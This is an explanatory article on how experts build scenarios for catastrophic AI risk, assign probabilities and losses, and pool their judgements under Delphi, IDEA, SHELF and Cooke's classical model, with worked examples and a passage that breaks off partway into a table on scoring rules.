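# Expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk: who writes the scenarios, who assigns the probabilities and who estimates the losses

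## What has to be estimated, and whose job is each part?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause harm on a very large scale, or help people cause it, for example by disabling a power grid or engineering a disease. Governments and companies that have to plan for such events want to know how likely they are and how much damage they would do. For older dangers, the estimates come largely from records, as when an insurer uses decades of claims to price cover for house fires. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, has not yet caused a catastrophe, so no such records exist. The estimates rely on people's judgement instead, and the structured procedures for getting numbers from experts and combining them are called expert elicitation.

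The experts' work has three parts, one for each question that a risk analysis answers. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) lists these questions as what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. It defines risk as the full set of answers, written as triplets (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage.

### One attack, three jobs

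The scenario author, who may be a person or an organisation, first writes an account of what happens. For example, criminals attack a large cloud provider, one of the few companies whose data centres run the software of banks, hospitals and government offices. They use an AI agent to find an unknown flaw in the software the provider uses to manage its machines. With the agent's help, they take over the update system and shut down every server in one region, and the provider needs six days to restore service. Before anyone estimates a probability or a loss, the scenario author has already decided whether the outage lasts six days or six weeks, whether the backups survive, and whether customers can move their work to another region in the meantime.

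The next job is to judge how likely such an attack is in a given year. That takes knowledge of attackers, of what AI agents can do and of the provider's defences. Estimating the loss requires knowing how many firms depend on the region, how long they can trade without it, and how many of their customers would buy a week later instead. A security researcher may estimate the probability well and the loss badly, while an actuary may do the opposite. Anyone who supplies either number is an estimator. Pricing a scenario means assigning it both a probability and a loss, whether or not anyone sells insurance on it.

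Each scenario on such a list stands for a family of similar events. Kaplan and Garrick's example is "pipe break" in a reactor, which covers breaks of many sizes, each with slightly different damage. Similarly, a five-day outage and a six-day outage belong in the same scenario. The scenario writer must also define the scenarios so that no event falls under two of them, or the estimators will count it twice.

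### From scenarios to sums of money

Insurers estimate frequency, which is how often an event is expected, usually per year, and severity, which is the size of the loss when it happens. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts its analysis of AI risk from a standard insurance model that combines the two. Events arrive at random at a steady average rate, λ (lambda), each event causes a loss of random size, Z, and the total loss over a period is the sum of the Zs. If the size of a loss does not depend on how many events occur, the expected annual loss is λ multiplied by the average of Z. With several scenarios, the estimator calculates this for each and adds the results. The expected annual loss is the mean of the distribution of yearly losses, and Verisk, a firm that builds catastrophe models for insurers, calls it "average annual loss" in its explainer *Modeling Fundamentals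 What Is AAL*.

The figures below are invented. Scenario A is the six-day outage; in scenario B the attack spreads to several providers and destroys their backups.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected annual loss | Share of total | Yearly chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | 20% | about 1.1% |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | $2 trillion | $2 billion | 80% | 0.1% |

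B is a tenth as likely as A but forty times as costly, so it accounts for four-fifths of the total expected loss of $2.5 billion. A loss distribution has a heavy tail when a few extreme outcomes account for much of the average.

The last column gives the chance of losing at least a given amount, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the scenarios that would cost that much. Only B counts towards the chance of losing $2 trillion, while both A and B count towards the chance of losing at least $50 billion. Catastrophe modellers plot these values as an exceedance curve. They also convert them into return periods, which Verisk explains as the average interval between events of that size. A loss of $50 billion or more would have a return period of about 91 years, and a loss of $2 trillion would have a return period of 1,000 years.

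Kaplan and Garrick thought the curve mattered more than the average, and they called the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" misleading. For example, Scenario B has the same expected annual loss as a $2 billion bill that arrives every year. An insurer could cover the yearly bill from premiums, but a single loss of $2 trillion would ruin any insurer that carried it alone, even if its customers had always paid premiums equal to the average loss.

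The total also depends mostly on the probability of B, which has the least evidence behind it. If the true chance of B is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the estimate, the total falls from $2.5 billion to $0.7 billion. If it is 1 in 100, ten times the estimate, the total rises to $20.5 billion. A tenfold error in A's probability would move the total only to about $2 billion or $7 billion.

### Why past losses do not settle the matter

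Waiting for data would not help much, because thirty years without B would barely distinguish between estimates that differ a hundredfold. If B has a 1 in 100 chance each year, there is a 74% chance that thirty years will pass without it. At 1 in 1,000 that chance is 97%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 99.7%.

Frontier AI also lacks thirty years of comparable records. A record from three years ago involves weaker models, and attackers and defenders who had less practice with them. The insurance model uses a constant rate λ for convenience, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution of losses may also shift over time, with the worst cases getting worse. They warn against what the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, which is assuming that the worst event on record is the worst possible. Records of ordinary outages and cyberattacks still have some use, but more for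 estimating the cost of a day's downtime than the chance of an unprecedented attack.

Most later writers rely on a distinction that the economist Knight made in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where the odds can be measured. Anyone can calculate the odds for dice, and although nobody can calculate the odds of a house fire from first principles, an insurer can count fires among many similar houses. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group, such as a manufacturer's decision whether to expand a factory. The manufacturer can name the possible outcomes but has no set of similar cases from which to work out their odds. The attack on the cloud provider is mostly a case of uncertainty. Knight added that the difference is one of degree, since nothing is wholly unlike everything else, and that people in the manufacturer's position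 still form an estimate and a view of how far to trust it. They can also check the estimate, at least indirectly, by looking at how the same person's judgements have turned out in other situations.

Kaplan and Garrick were more willing to put numbers on such cases. They used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, which they defined by comparison with a lottery. A person who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is exactly as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Without data, they wrote, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability." That seems right, but the lottery only explains what an estimator means by 1 in 1,000. Showing that the estimate is right would still require Knight's group of similar cases, which is missing here.

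Both approaches assume that somebody has thought of the event. Knight only briefly mentioned events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. Carpenter and colleagues regard such events as the harder problem for AI and call it "radical uncertainty", a term from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. They compare AI with medicine, where a new drug may damage the liver at an unknown rate, but doctors know what liver damage looks like, what it costs and which tests reveal it. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for frontier AI. Carpenter and colleagues sort events into those that people have observed, those they have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has yet imagined.

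Critics of an early study of nuclear reactor safety had made a similar complaint, that any list of accidents is finite and the frightening ones are those left off it. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a line labelled "other" and asking what probability it should have. They pointed out that there is always at least one piece of evidence, which is that no such accident has happened yet. They also observed that the objection applies equally to any alternative to reactors. The extra line is useful, but it helps with the probability far more than with the loss, because estimators have very little basis for estimating the loss from an event that nobody has described. In practice, an unlisted scenario is usually counted as zero in the total. If the table above had left out scenario B, the expected annual loss would have been $0.5 billion, and the estimators could not have corrected the error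 however careful they were.

### Who needs the numbers

Insurers need these estimates most directly. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions for a risk that private insurers can cover, including that someone can assess its probability and severity, that the largest possible loss has a limit, and that customers' losses are independent of one another. The paper compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements rather than contract wording. It finds that some companies sell cover for AI errors while others exclude AI from their policies. The threat that fits the conditions worst is the failure of one widely used AI model, which could produce claims from many customers at once. The cloud scenarios could do the same, which is one reason an insurer cannot treat B as a larger version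 of a house fire.

Governments have an interest in these estimates even where nobody buys insurance, because the public is likely to bear part of any loss that private firms cannot. Regulators may also want to compare an estimate with a limit on tolerable risk. Developers have to decide whether to release a model and work out what liability they would take on by doing so. To decide on release, a developer may only need to know whether the risk is above some threshold, but an insurer needs a figure in money to set a premium, so an estimate that is enough for the developer may not help the insurer.

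### Three ways to organise the work

A single team can do every part of the work. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping scenario and estimate close together. They object that researchers now measure what a model can do, often because a test happens to exist, without tracing how that ability would lead to harm, so nobody turns the test score into a risk estimate. A scenario laid out step by step lets the estimator see which steps depend on each other. For example, an attacker who can find the flaw in the provider's software can probably also exploit it, so multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent gives too low a figure. Touzet and colleagues' argument doesn't strictly require the same people to do both tasks. The weakness of a single team is that nobody outside it has to agree with the result.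 They suggest that developers do the modelling, independent experts audit it and regulators compare the output with limits set in advance.

In a second approach, used in expert surveys and forecasting tournaments, organisers write questions and a panel answers them. The organisers might ask how likely it is that an AI-aided attack will cause more than $50 billion of damage before 2030. The panel adds outside judgement, and many independent answers can offset individual errors. But panellists answer only what the organisers thought to ask, and a one-line question leaves each of them to imagine a different attack. Carpenter and colleagues criticise prediction markets, where people bet on events, on the same grounds, saying that most of the prompts are vague.

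The remaining option is for one body to write detailed scenarios and another to estimate their probabilities and losses. The US Treasury already does part of this for terrorism by sending insurers a description of an attack and asking them to estimate their losses, but not the attack's probability. Carpenter and colleagues propose a fuller version for AI. The arrangement is a separation of roles if the authors and estimators are different people who do not influence each other's work. This guards against authors' attachment to their own scenarios, but estimators may misread a scenario and have nobody to ask.

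### What the EU asks of developers

The most detailed official demand for such estimates follows the single-team pattern. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text.

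A developer that signs up commits to identify the large-scale risks of its model and to write scenarios for each, in an "appropriate" number and level of detail. It then uses those scenarios to build a risk model and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It compares the result with acceptance criteria that it has set and justified itself, adding a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Before the model goes on the market, the developer sends the modelling results, the estimates and a justification to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI.

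Independent evaluators test models, and a developer may interview outside experts or convene a panel when it gathers information. But the developer remains responsible for the scenario, the estimate and the decision that the risk is acceptable. The commitments on scenarios and estimates do not require different people to do the two jobs.

The estimates need not be numbers either. The European Commission's text allows a score such as "moderate" or "critical", or a pairing such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, as well as ranges in percentages and euros. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell (2025) says qualitative assessments produce adjectives, while quantitative ones produce a probability distribution of outcomes. One reason to allow adjectives when data are poor is that a precise figure can suggest knowledge that nobody has. But a developer could then put scenarios A and B in the same box, "unlikely"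 and "high", even though B's expected annual loss is four times A's.

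## How are experts questioned, and how are their answers combined?

People who want a numerical estimate usually ask several experts, who usually disagree. The organiser then has to decide how much the experts may see of each other's answers and how to combine those answers into one estimate. Many organisers improvise these procedures. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, cite a review of 25 industry submissions to NICE, the body that decides which treatments England's health service should pay for. Of these, 23 relied on expert judgement in some form, but only four appraisals gave specific details of the method.

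A protocol sets the procedure before anyone answers. In the four best-known protocols, Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's classical model, each expert first answers alone. Experts give a probability for an event and usually a set of quantiles for a quantity, such as the number of days a cloud provider would be down. An expert whose 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are 1, 6 and 40 days thinks the outage has a 5% chance of lasting less than one day, a 50% chance of lasting more than six days and a 5% chance of lasting more than 40.

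### Delphi: anonymous rounds

RAND, a research institute that advised the US military during the Cold War, developed the Delphi method. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, RAND's Helmer and Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but after more rounds of questionnaires the range narrowed to between 167 and 360.

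*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) sets out the procedure. Experts answer a questionnaire in rounds, and the organisers never reveal who gave which answer, which reduces the pressure to agree with a senior colleague. Between rounds, the organisers send everyone a statistical summary of the answers, and each expert may revise their own. At the end, the organisers report a statistic for the group, so the experts don't have to negotiate a joint view.

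In most of RAND's experiments, the spread of answers shrank with every round. This doesn't necessarily mean the answers became more accurate, since people may move towards the middle because they have learned something about the subject or only because they have seen the group's answers. RAND later published a harsh review of its own method, *Delphi Assessment*, in which Sackman (1974) called Delphi unreliable and "scientifically unvalidated".

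Experimental results are more favourable to Delphi. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed studies that compared Delphi with combining people's separate answers. Delphi did better in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. But the review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods, so the benefit may come more from structure in general than from Delphi's particular rules.

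For risk work, the European Food Safety Authority adapted Delphi so that experts give a whole probability distribution. The organisers stop after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not the experts agree, and average the results. Soares and colleagues describe a study of this kind in which three melanoma specialists estimated how often the cancer would spread in a certain way. They answered, read each other's anonymous figures and reasons, and answered again. When such an exercise is run by email, experts may not follow the written instructions. O'Hagan (2019) reports in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that in the Authority's first attempt, the experts had clearly either not read or not understood them.

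### IDEA: discuss, then answer again alone

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) grew out of the Australian government's requests for better biosecurity decisions, and researchers later tested it in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The main difference from classic Delphi is that the experts talk to each other. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommend 10 to 20 participants from varied backgrounds, because age, publications and reputation are poor guides to who will judge well.

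Each expert first investigates the question alone. For the chance of an event, they give the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best guess. They give the extremes first so that they don't settle on a best guess and add a little on either side. For a quantity, they also say how sure they are that the truth lies within their range, and the analyst rescales the ranges to a common level of confidence. If an expert's best guess for the length of an outage is 10 days, their lowest estimate is 4 days, and they are 60% confident in their range, the lower end of an 80% range is 10 − 6 × (80/60) = 2 days.

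The analyst then circulates the answers under code names, and a facilitator leads a discussion so that panellists can share evidence and clear up different readings of the question. On the cloud attack, for instance, one panellist may have counted a partial outage while another counted only a total one. The panellists don't have to agree. They each answer again in private, and the analyst averages the second set of answers.

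In an example from the guide, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Their average best guess fell from 10.16 before the discussion to 0.32 after it, and the true figure was 0.14. However, only three people changed their answers, and all but one of the panel had said 0.5 or less to begin with, so taking the median of the first answers would also have removed most of the error. A field test reported in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) provides broader evidence that pooled answers are almost always more accurate than individual ones, and that feedback and discussion improve accuracy further.

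### SHELF: one distribution for the group

Under the Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF), the experts agree on a single probability distribution. O'Hagan, one of its developers, describes a workshop he ran in 2014 for a project commissioned by the UK Department of Health. Five experts estimated how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035.

The organisers had compiled a dossier of evidence so that nobody would rely only on what came easily to mind. The experts spent the morning on training, a practice round and the dossier. Each then privately wrote down limits beyond which they would be very surprised to find the true value, followed by a median and quartiles, which divide the possible values into four equally likely parts.

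The experts supply all these numbers themselves because a number in the question can shift the answer towards it. O'Hagan tested this on about 180 people taking his courses. He asked them how likely it was that more than 8 million people had given a certain answer in a census, and how likely it was that more than 2 million had. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities to both, on average, than those who saw the 2 million question first.

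The facilitator then reveals the individual answers, and the experts argue over the differences. They rarely end up believing the same thing, so the facilitator asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. In O'Hagan's experience, experts have always managed to agree on that. He also thinks this question avoids a problem with averaging, which can turn five people's distributions into one that nobody believes.

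The danger is that a confident or senior person sways the group. At the 2014 workshop, the experts agreed on a 20% chance that the rate would rise by more than 4%, although only one of them had privately given a chance below 25%. O'Hagan says they had reasons, but these are missing from the written record, and he concedes that a reader would rightly wonder whether the result was defensible.

### Cooke's classical model: weights from an exam

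In the model that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for a set of test questions from their own field, often about ten, to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts don't. The experts need not agree or even meet. In one study that Soares and colleagues describe, the experts projected rates of antibiotic resistance, and the ten test questions were about the same rates in past periods.

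The three quantiles divide the possible answers to each question into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest quantile, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% above the highest quantile. Over ten questions, that means 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 answers. If the actual counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, six answers fall outside the expert's ranges instead of the expected one, so the ranges are much too narrow.

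The calibration score measures how surprising those counts would be if the expert were well calibrated. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, give the formula. The analyst first compares the observed shares, s, with the expected shares, p, using a quantity called relative information:

I = Σ s × ln(s/p) = 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) ≈ 0.75

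The test statistic is 2nI, where n is the number of questions, which here gives 2 × 10 × 0.75, or about 15. The analyst compares this with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard reference curve for how far counts stray by chance. The resulting p-value is the expert's calibration score. Here it is about 0.002, so a well-calibrated expert would do this badly in about two of every thousand exams.

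A colleague whose answers fell 1, 4, 4 and 1 would score about 0.83, more than 400 times as much. An expert could also score fairly well with uselessly wide ranges. If all ten answers fell inside the 90% ranges, five on each side of the median, the score would be about 0.55. The analyst therefore multiplies calibration by an information score, which is higher when the expert's distributions are more concentrated. Information scores differ much less between experts than calibration scores do, so calibration mostly determines the weights.

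Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. To choose the cut-off, the analyst scores the weighted panel on the test questions as if it were one more expert, and picks the value that gives the best score. The final estimate is the weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions, though sometimes one expert has all the weight.

### Do earned weights beat equal weights?

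In an early comparison, Cooke and a colleague found that earned weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. But, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, they tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. They also measured success as calibration multiplied by information, which is the formula the weights come from.

The best test so far deals with the first of those problems. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, used 49 studies in which 530 experts had answered 580 test questions. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's questions and scored the result on the rest, repeating this with different splits. Earned weights did better in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result that lopsided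 would be about 1 in 5 million.

The advantage of earned weights came entirely from narrower distributions. Their calibration score averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Cooke and his co-authors call this a modest penalty and consider the extra precision well worth it. Someone who mainly feared an overconfident estimate of a catastrophe might reasonably disagree.

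They also tested whether some experts are better than others or were just lucky. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts who differed only by chance. If the real experts also differed only by chance, the real panel's average calibration would have been expected to beat 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. About three-quarters of the 530 experts also failed the usual statistical test of calibration, so experts can't be relied on to give good ranges.

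The exam identifies differences in skill, but the weights it produces are unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 test questions, and Cooke and his co-authors recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of leaving out three questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and his co-authors concluded that the evidence supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

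Critics think ten questions are too few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Nane and Cooke accept that the chi-squared approximation is not very good with so few questions and that the score detects only large differences, but they say large differences are usually present.

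A newer objection is that when test questions are related, a single surprise can make a good forecaster fail. If AI progress in some year is faster than everyone expected, the answers to ten questions about that year may all land in the top bin. Calleo (2026) simulated this problem in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* and found that the usual score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Calleo also examined three social-science studies and estimated that their 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones.

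At that rate, ten questions would count as about six. In the worked example, the simplest of Calleo's corrections would then cut the test statistic from 15.0 to about 9.0 and multiply the expert's score by 16, from 0.002 to about 0.03. The expert would still look overconfident. Adding more questions of the same kind helps only up to a limit. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them will count as no more than about 15 unrelated questions.

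O'Hagan objects instead that people are bad at giving 5% and 95% quantiles. In a small experiment, he asked people to imagine driving a passenger to the airport and to give a journey time they were either "95% sure" or "almost sure" not to exceed. Whichever wording he used first, the average answer was about 90 minutes. If experts take "95%" to mean simply "very likely", the calibration score partly measures how they read the instructions.

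None of these tests covers the questions that the panels met to answer. Analysts can only score forecasts on questions whose answers are known, so they check whether experts' performance on some test questions predicts their performance on others. That is reasonable for antibiotic resistance, where questions about the past and the future have the same form. For AI catastrophe, the test questions might concern last year's cyberattacks or the length of past cloud outages, and skill at these may not carry over to an attack that has never happened.

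Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation with calibration for AI risk, and the evidence supports at least testing the experts on a panel. It is less clear how much the test results should determine each expert's weight. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), which used language models as the experts, simple averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but became fragile when unreliable ones were added. Dropping or down-weighting the worst performers therefore seems easier to defend than giving all the weight to whoever did best on ten questions.

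### What the pooling rule does to the answer

Even when experts are weighted equally, there are different formulas for combining their answers, and for rare events the choice of formula can matter more than the weights. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of the $2 trillion attack on several cloud providers at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 7.0%, and the median is 1%.

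Another option is to average the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. Multiplying the three experts' odds and taking the cube root gives 0.0136, which is a probability of about 1.3%. Statisticians call this the geometric mean of odds, and for a yes-or-no event it is the same as logarithmic pooling with equal weights.

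| Rule | Pooled chance | Expected annual loss | Pooled chance if the lowest estimate were 0.001% | Pooled chance if the highest estimate were 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.0% | $141 billion | 7.0% | 13.7% |
| Median | 1% | $20 billion | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | $27 billion | 0.3% | 1.9% |

The same three answers give an expected annual loss of $20 billion or $141 billion, depending on the method used to calculate it, which many readers of the final figure will never see.

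The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. A one-in-three chance that the true figure is 20% contributes almost 7 percentage points to the mean, however low the other two estimates are. The drawback is that one alarmed panellist can largely determine the mean, while the most sceptical has almost no influence. Cutting the lowest estimate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, leaves the mean at 7.0%.

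Using the median amounts to treating extreme answers as mistakes. That would have worked well for the starfish, but it would work badly if the expert who said 20% knew about a flaw the other two had never heard of. The median would be the same whether that expert said 2% or 90%.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who have looked at much the same evidence and whose estimates are off by some multiple, equally likely to be too high or too low. If a discovery doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds also double, whether the analyst pools before or after the news. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. Doubling the odds for the pooled 7.0% gives 13.1%, while doubling each expert's odds and then averaging the probabilities gives 11.8%. A drawback of the geometric mean is that a single estimate of zero makes the pooled estimate zero, whatever the other experts say.

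There is no record of AI catastrophes to show which rule does best. The arithmetic mean is probably safer if the organiser is worried about missing a danger that only one expert has noticed, and the geometric mean if the organiser is worried about a panellist who exaggerates. The organiser should at least choose the rule before seeing the answers. Hemming and colleagues advise publishing the individual estimates next to the pooled one, which lets readers try other rules.

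When experts give whole distributions, the pooled result also depends on what is averaged. Cooke and colleagues imagine two experts, one 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and the other 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging their quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely, while averaging their probabilities gives a distribution that covers both ranges. IDEA's users mostly average quantiles because the method is quick and easy to explain, though Hemming and colleagues acknowledge recent evidence that it performs poorly.

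Cooke and his co-authors report that 48 experts on a food-safety panel estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across 570 forecasts in the 49 studies, averaging medians typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as taking the median of an equally weighted combination of the experts' distributions, and 1.65 times as large as taking the median of a combination that used earned weights. Much of the improvement therefore comes from asking experts for ranges and combining those instead of averaging medians, and this can be done without an exam.

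Estimates of losses are harder to average than probabilities because a loss, unlike a probability, has no upper limit. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts have very heavy tails, and uses simulations to show that averages of these forecasts may never stabilise. The hundredth panellist may therefore change the average loss as much as the second did.

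### Is a probability the right thing to ask for?

An expert who has studied a question for years and one who is guessing can both answer "25%". In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that it is important to record this difference. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI apocalypse.) Lohn proposes using three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I).

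Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, but not the other three, so the triplet [C, N, I] for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. C is what Lohn calls Belief, the strength of the evidence in favour. Plausibility is whatever the evidence has not ruled out, which is C + I, or 4/6. A probability estimate based only on the faces seen is C/(C + N), or 1/3.

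A stated probability of 25% can therefore come from very different states of knowledge. An expert who thinks they know all they need to, and gives catastrophe one chance in four, would answer [0.25, 0.75, 0]. An expert who has almost no evidence, but three times as much against catastrophe as for it, would answer [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The first expert's Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25, while the second's are 0.001 and 0.997. Some people who say "25%" may mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], in which case they are reporting Belief and calling it probability.

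People whose estimates are far apart may still agree about part of the question. Lohn takes two groups from an earlier study, one sceptical and one worried, who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and 25%. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then see equally little evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about how much evidence there is against one. This is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked either group for triplets. Lohn thinks it more likely that they disagree about both kinds of evidence, judging by the arguments each group found persuasive.

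Combining triplets takes more work than averaging probabilities. Suppose expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and expert B 20%, and both are certain of the opposite for the remainder, giving [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies each part of A's triplet by each part of B's:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

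Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts the contradictory 0.29 as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards it and divides the rest by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. The combined certainty of catastrophe is about 4%, far below what either expert said. That is justified if A and B have separate evidence, since two independent reasons to doubt a catastrophe are stronger than one, but it's wrong if they have read the same papers, because the same doubts are counted twice.

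Lohn works through other cases, with these results:

| How the analyst reads the two experts | Their triplets | Rule | Combined triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant about the remainder | [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8] | Dempster or Yager | [0.32, 0, 0.68] |
| Certain of no catastrophe for the remainder | [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0] | Dempster | [0.042, 0.958, 0] |
| Certain of no catastrophe for the remainder | [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0] | Yager | [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] |
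| As above, but only 30% reliable | [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] | Dempster | [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] |
| As above, but only 30% reliable | [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] | Logarithmic pooling | [0.052, 0.248, 0.7] |

The combined Belief ranges from 3% to 32%, depending on how the analyst interprets "15%" and "20%" and which rule the analyst uses to combine them. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling when experts are interpreting the same evidence. This is probably true of most AI panels, since their members tend to read the same papers and test results. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules that give strange and varied results is an important shortcoming.

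The obvious reply is that an insurer cannot charge a triplet. A premium, or a decision about whether to release a model, needs a rule that turns three numbers into one action. Suppose the two versions of "25%" described the yearly chance of the $2 trillion attack:

| Rule for pricing | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
|---|---|---|
| Use Belief, C | $500 billion | $2 billion |
| Use C/(C + N) | $500 billion | $500 billion |
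| Split ignorance evenly between C and N | $500 billion | $998 billion |
| Use Plausibility, C + I | $500 billion | $1,994 billion |

Every rule gives the same expected annual loss for the expert with no ignorance, but for the other expert the result ranges from $2 billion to almost the full $2 trillion, and the evidence doesn't determine which rule to use. A regulator might act on Plausibility out of caution, but an insurer that set premiums that way would charge customers nearly the whole loss in advance. The formula C/(C + N) just restores the 25% that the triplet was supposed to improve on. It also breaks down when an expert has no opposing evidence, because it turns [0.15, 0, 0.85] into a probability of 100%.

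Triplets are also harder to check. Cooke's exam works because a 90% range should contain the truth nine times out of ten, but an expert who answers [0, 0, 1] to everything can never be wrong. Cooke and his co-authors say that analysts should be able to explain why they express uncertainty as probability and not as "fuzziness" or "imprecision". Lohn accepts that triplets may turn out less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities, but says the main reason for the change is to think and communicate more clearly about risk.

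Lohn's proposal would take little extra work for that purpose, because it keeps the question about probability and adds only two more, about how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. The lowest and highest plausible probabilities that IDEA asks experts for already provide some of the same information. An insurer could still set a price from the probability, and the extra answers would show how far that price might move once somebody learned more.

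## What makes experts answer honestly when the event may never happen?

Pooling experts' answers helps only if the experts report what they believe. An employee of an AI developer may want the risk to look small, a campaigner may want it to look large, and an expert on a flat fee has little reason to spend a week on a hard question. Forecasting tournaments deal with these problems by paying for accuracy. That works when the outcome is known soon, but an AI catastrophe may not happen for decades, if ever, and payment would be impossible after one that killed everyone.

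### Scoring rules and rare events

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. The rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

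Suppose a forecaster believes the $2 trillion attack on several cloud providers has a 1% chance of happening this year but considers reporting 0.1%.

| Report | Brier penalty if nothing happens | Brier penalty if the attack happens | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
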